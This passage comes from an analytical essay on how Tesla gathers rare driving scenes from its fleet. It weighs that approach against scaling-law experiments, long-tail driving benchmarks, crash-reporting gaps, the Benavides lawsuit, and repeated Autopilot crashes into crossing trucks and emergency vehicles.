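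By 2022 Tesla was also combining recordings from different cars. The software reconstructed each car's path and surroundings, aligned recordings of the same road, and merged them into a single three-dimensional model, which people checked. It could then label each new recording of that road in about half an hour, compared with several hours by hand, according to 42HOW's *2022 AI Day* (2022). The method suits lanes and kerbs, which stay in place while many cars pass, but helps much less with labelling temporary objects, such as a fire engine that is there for one night.

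Tesla's best-known figure for the manual work saved is hard to interpret. 42HOW reported that 12 hours of computing replaced five million hours of manual work on 10,000 roads, which would be 500 hours per road. Touretzky took the five million hours to be the length of the video that people had labelled.

### The parked car at the intersection

At its 2022 AI Day, Tesla presented an example of the complete loop. The software had mistaken a car parked near the entrance to an intersection for one waiting to enter it. In Touretzky's account, the software would have slowed down and yielded, while the human driver could tell that the car was unoccupied and drove past. The disagreement triggered a recording, and Tesla searched for similar scenes.

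According to 42HOW, Tesla collected 13,900 videos. *Robots, self-driving technology, and supercomputing centers* (Zheng and Tian, 2022) rounded this to 14,000 and reported that the videos came from the fleet or from simulation. After retraining, the software classified the car in the example as parked. Tesla made five upgrades that year to its data for judging how vehicles move, and accuracy rose from under 90% to over 95%.

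The error rate therefore fell by about half or more, which is a real improvement if the test stayed the same. But according to 42HOW, the number of test scenes grew with each upgrade, so the first and last percentages may not be fully comparable. Tesla also did not report how much the error rate would have fallen with an equal number of randomly chosen clips, or how often cars still yielded to parked vehicles on the road.

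It also matters that parked cars are common. If a car encounters a confusing one every 100 miles, a fleet driving 29 million miles a day encounters 290,000 of them daily. Tesla could then gather 13,900 clips in a day even if it captured only one in 20. This example shows that the loop can work for cases the fleet encounters very often, but a fire engine across a lane at night is a much harder test.

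### Collection for an end-to-end model

With FSD version 12, the purpose of the clips changed. The driver's own steering and braking can serve as the label, so a clip of manual driving can be useful even if nobody has labelled the fire engine in it. Object labels are still useful, however. Elluswamy (2025) explained in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* that the network can also learn to output vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries. He said these auxiliary outputs can help it choose the right action and help engineers find out what went wrong.

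The collection methods he listed for Tesla would have been familiar in 2021: explicit triggers, small networks that look for specific scenarios, and constant comparison of the model's predictions with what actually happened. His examples of rare events came from manual driving. In February 2026 he mentioned school buses and a fire engine crossing the road as things worth collecting. In a June 2026 talk with the same title, Elluswamy said that Tesla keeps adding to a database of long-tail situations and testing against it, but that he did not want to bore the audience with the details of how it finds them. He gave no current figures to compare with Karpathy's counts of triggers, clips and rounds.

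In all three talks, Elluswamy's main evidence that the approach works was a highway clip. A car ahead begins to lose control, and the Tesla brakes firmly before that car hits the barrier and bounces back towards its lane. He attributes the early reaction to training on many rare events. The reaction is impressive, but we cannot tell from a single successful clip how often the software fails in similar scenes, or which part of the training data led to the early braking.

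In a talk abstract from autumn 2025 on its *AI & Robotics* page, Tesla also says that finding real-world failures and reproducing them reliably gets harder as end-to-end models approach human performance. This is the rarity problem that Liu and Feng describe, as a developer encounters it. As the software makes fewer mistakes, drivers' habits also account for a larger share of the disagreements between software and driver.

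### The yield of the loop

For one configuration, the expected number of usable training examples is a product:

usable examples = miles × rate × P(trigger fires) × P(upload) × P(correct label)

The rate is the number of encounters per mile. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

This example assumes that a car meets a fire engine at an angle across a lane at night once every 100 million miles. The table follows a year's encounters through the loop, counting only the miles customers drive with FSD on. It splits the chance that the trigger fires into the chance that it is running and the chance that it then recognises the object.

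| Step | Assumed value | Expected number left per year |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters in 10.6 billion miles | 1 per 100 million miles | 106 |
| The trigger is running at that moment | 40% | 42 |
| The score is above the threshold | 50% | 21 |
| The clip reaches Tesla with enough video | 80% | 17 |
| The label is correct | 90% | 15 |

The 40% comes from the patent's example of a car that runs 40 of its 100 classifiers. The other percentages are guesses, and not especially pessimistic ones. Even so, only one encounter in seven produces a usable example, and at 15 usable examples a year, Tesla would need about 65 years to collect 1,000.

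Manual driving adds more examples. If Elluswamy's 500 years a day refers to driving time, and the average speed is 30 miles an hour, the whole fleet drives about 130 million miles a day, four and a half times the FSD figure. The yield would rise to about 69 examples a year, and collecting 1,000 would take about 14 years.

The factors multiply, so improving any of them raises the yield just as a larger fleet would. If the trigger ran all the time, the yield from FSD miles would rise from 15 to 38, the same gain Tesla would get from driving two and a half times as many miles. A competitor with fewer cars but better selection could partly make up the difference. If any factor is zero, the yield is zero no matter how many miles the fleet drives.

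Lowering the threshold makes the trigger more likely to fire, but it also produces more false alarms. If the trigger fired wrongly once every 100,000 miles while it is running, a year of FSD driving would produce about 42,000 false alarms against 21 real fire engines, and reviewers would look through roughly 2,000 clips for each real one. The same error rate would hardly matter for parked cars at intersections, which are far more common. For rare objects, either the trigger has to be extremely precise or reviewers have to sort through a large number of clips.

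### When the model and the driver are both wrong

Comparing the software with the driver reveals a software error only if the driver responds correctly. If an unlit trailer blocks a dark road and neither the software nor the driver reacts, a trigger based on disagreement does not fire. If most drivers pass cyclists too closely, end-to-end training can even teach the software to do the same.

The gap is serious for driver assistance, because a crash usually requires both the driver and the software to fail. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration examined crashes with Autopilot in use and could establish the driver's response to the hazard in 135 of them. In 82% of those 135, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all, according to the agency's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In those cases, braking gave no useful warning of the software's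 mistake.

A large fleet reduces the problem, because other drivers will be paying attention when they meet the same kind of trailer, and their braking will reveal the error. Comparison with later video also helps, because it does not depend on the driver. Neither helps much when conditions such as glare or darkness hide the object from nearly everyone until it is too late.

Disagreement can also occur when the software has made no mistake. A Tesla owner posting on a forum as S4WRXTTCS estimated that more than half of their takeovers happened simply because they wanted to drive. This is one person's impression, but Tesla still has to separate such takeovers from corrections before it uses them, or the network will learn from noise.

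### Objects without a trigger

The same owner asked how anyone could create a trigger for something the car cannot detect. A classifier needs at least a hundred or so examples, so somebody must already have noticed the object and found pictures of it. General triggers can help find unfamiliar objects. For example, a trigger can record any hard braking on a road where the software detects no obstacle, and a reviewer may then discover a new kind of obstacle. But if the driver steers smoothly around the object, or it stands in the next lane, the car records nothing because nothing unusual happens.

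Motional, a developer of driverless taxis, reverses this order by collecting data first and searching it afterwards. Its cars log their sensor data, and a more powerful perception system in the cloud then processes the logs and compares its results with what the car detected at the time. Objects that the car missed go into a separate data set, as Motional's *Mining For Scenarios To Help Better Train Our AVs* (2022) describes. This method doesn't require a driver's mistake or a trigger for the particular object. When Motional started driving in Santa Monica, its cars met many pedestrians carrying surfboards, which had not appeared in its data from other cities. Motional can also search its old logs for new categories like this.

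Tesla can run the same comparison on the clips it receives, and its automatic labelling works in a similar way. But it cannot search driving that its cars never uploaded, so a new trigger catches only future encounters. Motional can choose what to look for after the driving, but its approach would be very expensive for millions of cars, and its cloud system may miss the same objects as the car.

### Predictions that never steer the car

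Shadow mode is an open-loop test, meaning the model's output has no effect on what happens next. The human driver steers, so the model makes every prediction from camera images taken at positions the driver chose.

When the model drives, its own small errors change what the cameras record. A car at 30 metres a second with its heading off by a tenth of a degree moves sideways by about five centimetres a second. In shadow mode this error would hardly show as a disagreement, because the driver keeps returning the car to the middle of the lane. If the model is in control and doesn't correct the error, the car drifts a metre in 20 seconds, and recordings of careful drivers contain few examples of a car that far off. Elluswamy warned in 2025 that a model trained simply on lots of driving data might look "amazing" in open-loop tests and still drive poorly.

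Customers who drive with FSD on test the software in closed loop, because its steering affects the situations it has to handle next. For scenes too rare or dangerous to wait for, Tesla has trained a second network as a simulator. The simulator uses recent video and the driving model's action to generate the next frames for all eight cameras, and the driving model responds to those. Tesla replays old failures in the simulator to check whether newer software handles them. It also alters real clips, for instance making a car in the next lane cut in, and uses the simulator for further training with penalties for collisions.

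This fills part of the gap that shadow mode leaves, provided the simulator reproduces the details that matter to the test. In a clip that Elluswamy showed in February 2026, newer software gave more room to a pedestrian with a dog, but the simulator had left out a stop sign from the original scene. Elluswamy pointed out the omission and said the sign was not the important detail there. That is reasonable for a test of how the car passes a pedestrian, but the same omission could change the result of a test at an intersection. A simulator trained on fleet recordings may also reproduce an overturned trailer badly if very few of the recordings show one.

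### Crashes that Tesla does not hear about

NHTSA found in April 2024 that Tesla did not receive data from every crash, even though a crash is the clearest sign that something went wrong. Tesla largely received data only when a crash set off a pyrotechnic device, such as an airbag, a seat-belt pre-tensioner or the system that lifts the bonnet to protect pedestrians. The car also needed a mobile connection and an antenna that had survived the crash. NHTSA's review found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla's remote reporting had missed.

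In the agency's national data for 2021, only 18% of police-reported crashes involved an airbag deployment, so Tesla probably had no automatic report of most of its cars' milder crashes. The figure doesn't give the exact share Tesla missed, because seat-belt pre-tensioners can fire without an airbag and Teslas may not crash in the same way as other cars. Other triggers, such as one for hard braking, may still have sent Tesla clips from some of the crashes it missed, without identifying them as crashes.

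NHTSA also noted that most of the other makers it asked relied mainly on customer claims to learn about crashes, so Tesla probably knew more about its crashes than they did about theirs. The finding weakens the stronger claim that a connected fleet reports its own failures. Milder crashes are much more common than severe ones, and a car that scrapes a barrier at low speed may have made the same perception error as one that hits it at 70 miles an hour. Tesla has cited limits in its own data and labelling in connection with crashes in poor visibility.

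Coverage may have improved since then. In 2026, Tesla's *Article 39* page reported major and minor collisions separately, with 48% to 59% fewer minor ones under FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla must therefore be detecting some less serious collisions, though how many depends on where it draws the line between minor and major. It can also count a collision without having the video that retraining would require.

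### The recording of the Benavides crash

A lawsuit in Miami produced unusually detailed evidence of what happens to a car's data when its airbags fire. On the evening of 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran past the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked truck. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, had looked away to pick up his phone.

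Within about three minutes of the crash, the car had combined its camera video, vehicle data and other records into one file, called a collision snapshot, and sent it to Tesla, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which is sharply critical of the company. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* reports court testimony that this was standard practice for such crashes. The times in the two accounts agree, with the crash at 9:14 p.m. local time and the file dated 9:16 in the server logs.

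In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Koopman, who has taken part in similar cases, described what routinely happens after a crash. The car "phones home" with data on whether Autopilot was on and on the driver's steering and braking, and plaintiffs commonly obtain the resulting spreadsheet. He had no direct knowledge of the Benavides case.

For years Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the snapshot. In October 2024 a hacker working for them examined a copy of the memory of the car's Autopilot computer and found the data, along with the server's confirmation. Tesla then acknowledged that the file had been on its servers all along. Electrek accuses the company of lying and misdirecting the police. Tesla denies hiding anything. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called its handling of the data "clumsy" but not improper, and told the jury, "We didn't think we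 had it, and we found out we did." He said the company would have been glad to have the recording earlier, because it showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

The judge did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it. In 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and made it liable for $243 million. Tesla said the verdict was wrong and asked the judge to overturn it or order a new trial, calling the dispute over the data irrelevant.

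The case shows that a detailed recording of a severe crash could reach Tesla within minutes as early as 2019. The plaintiffs' lawyer said that Tesla used the recording in its own analysis of the crash, but the case does not show whether engineers trained a network on it.

The recording also suggests that labelling the truck correctly would have fixed only part of the problem. In the annotated video that the jury saw, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, but keeps planning a path through the spot where the couple were standing. A car at 60 miles an hour covers 170 feet in about two seconds. Retraining would have had to make the car detect obstacles earlier, respond to them differently, or both.

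## What experiments show about more data and rare cases

A correctly labelled clip is useful only if training on it improves the network's performance in new scenes of the same kind. Several research groups have found that driving models improve on average as their training data grows, but that each further gain takes far more data than the one before. In rare situations, the results depend more on which scenes the researchers added than on how many.

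### The arithmetic of scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as its training data, size or computing power grows. For data, the usual formula is a power law:

error = a·N^(−b)

N is the amount of training data, for example in hours of driving. Researchers train the same model on several amounts of data, measure its error each time, and fit the constants a and b to the results. b sets how fast the error falls as N grows. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with slope −b.

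If a maker increases its data from N₁ to N₂, the error is multiplied by (N₂/N₁)^(−b). Halving the error therefore requires 2^(1/b) times as much data.

| b | Doubling the data cuts the error by | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 19% | 10 times | about 2,200 times |
| 0.188 | 12% | 40 times | about 210,000 times |
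| 0.1 | 7% | about 1,000 times | 10 billion times |

Each further halving of the error takes the same multiple of data. With b = 0.3, a maker needs about 10 times the data to halve the error and about 100 times to cut it to a quarter. A real error curve may also level off above zero. For example, two careful drivers take slightly different paths through the same junction, so no model can predict every path exactly.

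### Driving models with more and more data

The value of 0.188 in the table comes from *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study involving the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The researchers trained an end-to-end model that used cameras and lidar on sets of 10,000 to 4 million recordings, the largest of which totaled about 30,000 hours. They then compared the model's planned path with the human driver's path in 1,300 test recordings. The average distance between the two paths followed a power law with b = 0.188. By that formula, 400 times as much data cut the error by about two thirds.

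Results were less regular in closed-loop tests, which used 100 scenes rebuilt in a simulator. Scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily, while compliance with traffic rules improved unevenly. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once a model follows human paths closely, small further corrections make little difference to safety in most scenes. Their two tests also used different scenes, which may explain part of the difference in results.

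A 2025 technical report on forecasting and planning, by Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo, suggests that the gap between open-loop and closed-loop measures is not universal. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the Waymo team found closer agreement between the two measures and worked out which model size makes the best use of a given amount of computing.

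Model size also mattered in a study at the chipmaker Nvidia. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a simple end-to-end model on 16 hours of driving, then doubled the amount nine times, up to 8,192 hours from more than ten countries. The model used three cameras to predict the car's path for the next three seconds. Training and test drives came from separate areas, so the model could not do well by remembering a road. At the upper end of the data range, the larger of two networks improved faster in lane keeping, lane changes and turns. If improvement slows as data is added, the network may therefore be too small for the data.

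Naumann and colleagues kept a realistic mix of driving at every dataset size and did not look for especially informative clips. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of the data, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. The study therefore measures the value of adding more ordinary driving data, since even its rarest category, the lane change, is something most drivers do every day.

In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) used a larger dataset, with up to 70 million video frames, and tested on difficult scenes. Their vision-language-action models start from a large model of images and text and learn to output driving actions. Li and colleagues argue that a handful of path points per scene gives such a large model too little to learn from, so they also trained some versions to predict camera images. The table shows the average path error over three seconds. The two TransFuser models are older designs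 included for comparison.

| Model | 70,000 frames | 700,000 frames | 70 million frames | Change in collision rate over the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, small | 2.59 m | 1.75 m | 1.26 m | −16% |
| TransFuser, large | 2.58 m | 2.14 m | 1.22 m | −24% |
| First version, actions only | 2.85 m | 1.54 m | 1.48 m | −14% |
| First version, also predicting images | 2.75 m | 1.60 m | 1.06 m | −25% |
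| Second version, actions only | 3.15 m | 1.42 m | 1.11 m | −22% |
| Second version, also predicting images | 2.53 m | 1.34 m | 1.06 m | −41% |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that models trained only on actions soon level off is too broad. It holds for the first version, whose error fell by just 4% with 100 times as much data, but the second version's error fell by 22% without any image prediction. The test also had only 100 scenes, so a few could account for much of the difference in collisions. Still, what a network learns from each clip clearly affects how much it gains from more clips.

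The last step also shows how much data these gains require. With 100 times as much data, the best reduction in collisions was 41%. Li and colleagues had enriched their training set with challenging and safety-critical events, so a random set of the same size might have reduced collisions less.

### How an average can hide a flat curve

Average error can fall while a model makes no progress on a rare class. Suppose that one test scene in 1,000 shows a rare obstacle, and that the model fails in half of these scenes however much data it has. In ordinary scenes, it fails 10% of the time at first, and this rate falls as a power law with exponent b = 0.3. With 1,000 times as much data, the failure rate in ordinary scenes drops to 1.26%, and the average over all scenes drops from 10.04% to 1.31%. A researcher who fitted a power law to the average would get b = 0.295 and see almost no sign of the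 problem, although the rare obstacle's share of all failures would have risen from 0.5% to 3.8%.

Error on a rare class can still fall as the data set grows. If a model's error on each class depended only on the number of examples of that class, with b = 0.188 for every class, a class with one ten-thousandth as many examples as another would have 5.6 times the error. That ratio would stay the same as the data set grew, because both errors would fall at the same relative rate. In practice, networks share some of what they learn between classes, which narrows the gap.

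Jeon and colleagues examined the internals of driving models to see which abilities improve with more data. They trained their main model to copy human drivers, using up to 80,000 nine-second scenes, or about 200 hours. The model receives the positions of other vehicles directly instead of camera images, so its mistakes arise after perception. The researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that test what information a network's internal values contain. They used one set of probes to predict where other vehicles would be one to four seconds later, and another to predict the car's own planned position over the same period.

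The model's driving in simulation improved up to about 20,000 scenes and then approached a plateau. The probes' readouts about other vehicles stopped improving earlier, at about 10,000 scenes. With more data, the model got better at ignoring distant vehicles, and its predictions improved most for vehicles driving straight ahead and much less for turning and reversing vehicles.

In the scenes that ended in a collision, the other vehicle stood out clearly in the network only during the last second. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 13 metres in that time, so detection then comes too late to avoid most crashes. The signal was weak and diffuse two, three and four seconds before the impact, when a prediction would have been useful.

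Jeon and colleagues then altered the numbers inside the network to change its prediction for another vehicle. The car's planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases, and some of the new paths avoided a collision. The planner could therefore often respond, but the prediction it needed came late, which a single score for driving quality would not show.

More data did reduce one fault. When the researchers removed all other vehicles from a scene, the model drove worse, although an empty road should be easier. It had apparently learned to rely on other traffic as a cue. This drop in performance shrank as the training set grew. The experiment used no more than 200 hours of training data, so we can't tell whether a larger network with far more data would also learn to recognise a dangerous vehicle earlier.

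### Adding the right scenes

If ordinary driving adds little for rare cases, the alternative is to choose which recordings to add. Zheng and colleagues tested this by sorting 2 million recordings into 23 types of scenario and picking two on which the model did badly. Judging by their labels, both involve moving between a main road and a side road. With the total number of recordings held constant, doubling the number of these two types cut the path error on them by 9.7% to 16.9%, and quadrupling it cut the error by 22.8% to 32.9%.

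Under the power law from the same study, doubling all 2 million recordings would cut the average error by about 12%. Doubling only the recordings of one rare type cut the error on that type by about as much, and it took only hundreds or thousands of additional recordings. We would expect this if a model's error on a type depends mainly on the number of examples of that type.

The result covers only two of 23 types, and neither is very rare. If a type has 500 recordings in a 15,000-hour set that reflects ordinary driving, a car meets it about once every 30 hours, or every 900 miles at 30 miles an hour. The fire engine across the lane at night, assumed to occur once in 100 million miles, is roughly 100,000 times rarer. Zheng and colleagues also measured path error in open-loop tests. In their main experiment, that error had kept falling even after the gains in closed-loop safety slowed.

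They also found that, as the training set grew, the model gradually became able to combine familiar elements in scenes and actions that were not in its training data. This is encouraging for the case for fleet-scale data collection, because it suggests that a fleet may not have to record every combination of object, road and motion.

Later experiments also support choosing data carefully, but additional ordinary driving data can make a model better or worse at unusual manoeuvres, depending on what the model has to learn from it. Li and colleagues trained models first on a large public set of mostly ordinary driving and then on a smaller set with harder manoeuvres. Two models that learned only from actions did worse than they would have without the first stage, because they had learned ordinary driving behaviour. The versions that also predicted images benefited from the first stage.

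Adding rare scenes can also improve a model very little. Xu and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini model on the 2,037 training clips in WOD-E2E, Waymo's set of rare scenes in 11 broad categories, and tested it on other rare scenes. The training raised its score from 7.14 to 7.22 on a scale that ends at 10. Using more cameras added another 0.08, about the same gain as from training on the rare clips, and sampling several possible paths added 0.09.

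### Real and generated rare scenes

Generated video could make more rare scenes available for training. Dashcams have already captured many, but a driving model designed for several cameras cannot train on video from just one. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes a real front-camera video, estimates how the car moved and generates the missing side and rear views. Only these added views of the rare event are artificial.

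They tested the result on Alpamayo R1, an end-to-end driving model from Nvidia that writes out its reasoning. All the retrained versions learned from 10,000 randomly chosen clips. Some also learned from rare scenes collected by Nvidia, or by Nvidia and Waymo, with either real or generated side views. Each version then drove through long-tail scenes in a closed-loop simulator. The table gives the collision rate, with the simulator's driving score in brackets (higher is better).

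| Additional training | Complex intersections | Cyclists | Uncommon vehicles | Work zones | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% (0.457) | 50% (0.534) | 50% (0.575) | 50% (0.683) | 58.8% (0.534) |
| Random clips only | 25% (0.659) | 0% (0.670) | 0% (0.733) | 0% (0.936) | 11.1% (0.716) |
| Random + Nvidia rare scenes, real views | 0% (0.743) | 0% (0.688) | 0% (0.758) | 0% (0.938) | 0% (0.764) |
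| Random + Nvidia rare scenes, generated views | 0% (0.747) | 0% (0.662) | 0% (0.717) | 0% (0.935) | 0% (0.748) |
| Random + Nvidia and Waymo rare scenes, real views | 12.5% (0.691) | 0% (0.691) | 0% (0.735) | 0% (0.958) | 5.6% (0.736) |
| Random + Nvidia and Waymo rare scenes, generated views | 12.5% (0.699) | 0% (0.689) | 0% (0.765) | 0% (0.950) | 5.6% (0.748) |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that training with generated views cut the collision rate from 58.8% in the original model to zero. Training on random clips alone cut it to 11.1%, and to zero in three of the four categories, probably because any additional training of this kind adapts the model to the cameras and roads in the test. The fair baseline for judging the benefit of rare scenes is therefore the model trained on random clips.

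In that comparison, the collision rate fell only for complex intersections, from 25% to zero, because the other three categories already had no collisions. With real side views, the driving score also rose for cyclists and uncommon vehicles and hardly changed for work zones. With generated views, intersections gained just as much, but the scores for cyclists and uncommon vehicles were slightly lower than those for random clips.

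Adding Waymo's rare scenes then raised the collision rate at intersections back to 12.5%, with both real and generated views. Liu and colleagues examined the two sources and found 671 Nvidia examples in which cones, closures or temporary markings changed the path through an intersection, compared with 52 from Waymo. In another 62 Nvidia examples, a worker or police officer directed traffic, which resembles Koopman's example of the worker holding a stop sign. The Waymo set had no such examples. Both sets used the label "complex intersection", but the Waymo scenes were mostly ordinary junctions with clear lanes.

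All these results come from very few scenes. The researchers ran 53 long-tail events twice each, but the percentages and averages in the table are consistent with only 18 scenes: eight intersections, six with uncommon vehicles, two with cyclists and two work zones. If so, the 12.5% figure represents one of the eight intersections. A model that had no collisions in 18 scenes could still have a true collision rate of up to about 15% in such scenes, at 95% confidence. The experiment shows that generated views can stand in for real ones in training, at least roughly, but it is too small to establish how much training on rare scenes reduces collisions in any category.

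### How current models do on rare scenes

Larger sets of rare scenes exist for testing, but they are tiny compared with a fleet's daily driving. WOD-E2E has 4,021 clips, which Xu and colleagues put at about 12 hours, and 1,505 of them are for testing. Human raters score three possible paths through each scene from 0 to 10. A model's path gets the score of the rated path it follows, minus deductions if it strays, but never less than 4.

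Poutine, the best of the models that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, averaged 7.99. Because the minimum score is 4, a model can average this much despite serious errors. A model that drove perfectly in two scenes out of three and turned the wrong way in the third would average 8.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, checked the planned paths more closely in 151 of the WOD-E2E scenes. Annotators compared each path with the one the recorded car drove and judged whether the difference introduced a new threat. The researchers defined 32 kinds of threat, drawn from California's driver handbook. Paths from their re-creation of Poutine added at least one threat in 65% of the scenes, and paths from RAP, another leading model, did so in 51%. Even among the paths with the highest rater scores, 40% added a threat.

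Most of these threats were less serious than a likely crash. Threats in the collision category appeared in 17% of Poutine's scenes and 9% of RAP's. The annotators were also told to flag every plausible future risk, and those who agreed most with one another were researchers on the project. The figures are therefore a strict measure of the models' safety, but even 9% would be a very high rate for a car without a supervising driver.

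Sun and colleagues also found that Poutine and RAP, which have different designs, tend to fail in the same scenes. Their sets of unsafe scenes overlapped by 73%, compared with about 40% if failures at those rates were unrelated. The overlap does not show whether both models lack the same kind of training example, which a fleet could supply, or whether the scenes are hard for some other reason.

KITScenes LongTail, the German dataset on which the best model averaged 5.06 out of 10, is smaller still. It has 1,000 nine-second scenarios, two and a half hours in total, with 400 set aside for testing. Wagner and colleagues recorded them over two years, mostly around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg and Mannheim and in the Black Forest. The best model, Alpamayo 2, was not trained on this dataset, so its score measures how well it handles rare scenes from an unfamiliar source.

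One finding by Wagner and colleagues suggests that the models have problems besides scarce examples. The models write out driving actions and then plan a path, and the two often disagree. When the researchers ignored the planned path and ran the written actions through a simple model of a car's motion, eight of the ten models scored higher. The two exceptions were Alpamayo 2 and its predecessor, the strongest planners in the test. For the other eight, the written actions were often a better response to a closed lane or an accident than the planned path. More clips of closed lanes might not fix that mismatch.

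The small test sets limit which improvements a tester can detect. Suppose retraining cuts a model's failure rate in rare scenes from 5% to 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, a tester would need about 900 scenes for each model, or somewhat fewer if both are tested on the same scenes. WOD-E2E has enough test clips overall, but any one of its 11 categories would have enough only if it held most of them. The dataset may have only a few examples, or none, of a particular configuration such as the fire engine at an angle.

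### From published experiments to a private fleet

Zheng and colleagues used 30,000 hours of driving, the largest of these training sets with a stated length. Tesla's whole fleet drives that much in about ten minutes, if Elluswamy's estimate of 500 years a day is right. The published curves don't show whether error would keep falling at the same rate with thousands of times more data. It might level off, as it did for Jeon and colleagues' small model, or fall faster, since Naumann and colleagues' larger network gained more from additional data. The sensors also differ from Tesla's. Zheng and colleagues used lidar, and Naumann and colleagues used three low-resolution cameras.

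For rare configurations, the number of recordings a fleet collects is much closer to the number used in the experiments. In the earlier illustration, Tesla collected 15 usable recordings of the fire engine a year from driving with FSD on, or 69 a year with manual driving included. The rare types in Zheng and colleagues' study had hundreds or thousands of recordings. If Tesla had 100 recordings of the fire engine, doubling them would take between a year and a half and seven years. At the rates of improvement in that study, doubling them would reduce error by 10% to 17%. With b = 0.188, halving the error would take 40 times as many recordings, which the fleet would need at least 57 years to collect.

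This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Path error during a manoeuvre differs from missing an obstacle, and a network that already handles fire engines, darkness and parked vehicles may need only a few examples of the combination. A direct test would train the same network several times, with 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 recordings of one configuration, and count how often each version misses it in new scenes and how often it brakes unnecessarily. Tesla has the recordings and computers to do this. Outside researchers cannot change the training data for Tesla's networks, so they have to rely on crashes, and the software, sensors and drivers may all differ from one crash to the next.

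## Crashes into stopped vehicles and crossing trucks across software versions

Tesla changed Autopilot's sensors, computers and software several times, but cars using it continued to drive into the sides of trucks crossing the road and to hit fire engines, police cars and road-maintenance trucks stopped in their lane. Tesla has known about the crashes with crossing trucks since 2016 and those with parked fire engines since at least 2018, so its engineers had years to look for recordings of similar situations and retrain the software on them.

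### Trucks crossing the road

In May 2016 a Model S on Autopilot drove under a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. NHTSA investigated and closed the case without seeking a recall, though it criticised how Tesla marketed Autopilot, according to AgriNews (2023). In March 2019 a driver in Delray Beach, Florida, switched on Autopilot in a Model 3, and about ten seconds later the car drove under a tractor-trailer crossing the highway, killing him.

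The third fatal crash happened in July 2023 in Warrenton, Virginia, where a Model Y traveling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural road. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

| Crash | Car | Sensors and computer | Perception software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, May 2016 | 2015 Model S | Hardware 1: one forward camera, radar | Mobileye's |
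| Delray Beach, March 2019 | 2018 Model 3 | Hardware 2.5, a revision of Hardware 2: eight cameras, radar | Tesla's own networks |
| Warrenton, July 2023 | 2023 Model Y | Hardware 3 or 4: cameras, no radar | Later versions of Tesla's networks |

The Williston crash is weak evidence about Tesla's fleet learning, because another company had built the perception system and its recordings came from a single camera. The Delray Beach and Warrenton crashes are a better comparison. Both cars ran Tesla's own networks, and Tesla had more than four years between the crashes to collect images of crossing trucks from a growing fleet. It also removed the radar during that time, so the Warrenton car had to detect the truck from camera images alone.

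We can't estimate from three crashes how often Autopilot failed to brake for a crossing truck. It may have braked correctly thousands of times for each failure, and attentive drivers will have prevented other crashes. Tesla can also point to its owner's manual, which warns that Autopilot may have limitations on roads other than limited-access highways, although drivers could still switch it on there. But the Warrenton crash rules out the strongest form of the fleet argument for crossing trucks, because the failure was still possible seven years after the first death.

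### Sixteen crashes at emergency scenes

On 13 August 2021 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE21-020, after identifying eleven crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked with emergency lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021). The crashes injured 17 people and killed one.

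NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, in June 2022. It dropped a crash in Laguna Beach from the series because the parked vehicle had been out of traffic with its lights off, and added six others, some into trucks that carry a crash cushion to protect road workers. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) lists the resulting sixteen crashes by date and place but does not give each car's hardware or software, so the last column of the table shows what Tesla was fitting to new cars at the time. The cars that crashed may have been older.

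| Year | Crashes | Places | Hardware in new cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | Culver City, California | Hardware 2 |
| 2019 | 2 | Norwalk, Connecticut; Cloverdale, Indiana | Hardware 3 from the spring |
| 2020 | 4 | West Bridgewater, Massachusetts; Cochise County, Arizona; Charlotte, North Carolina; Houston, Texas | Hardware 3 |
| 2021 | 8 | Mount Pleasant, South Carolina; Montgomery County, Texas; Lansing, Michigan; Belmont, California; Miami, Florida; San Diego, California; Orlando, Florida; Petaluma, California | Hardware 3, without radar in new Model 3 and Y cars from May |
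| January 2022 | 1 | Desert Center, California | Hardware 3 |

The Culver City car was a 2014 Model S, so it had Hardware 1. It hit the back of a fire engine parked along a freeway. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had relied too much on Autopilot, as the lawyer Ashleigh Krick noted when NHTSA opened investigation PE21-020. NHTSA's text gives the location of the Houston crash as El Paso.

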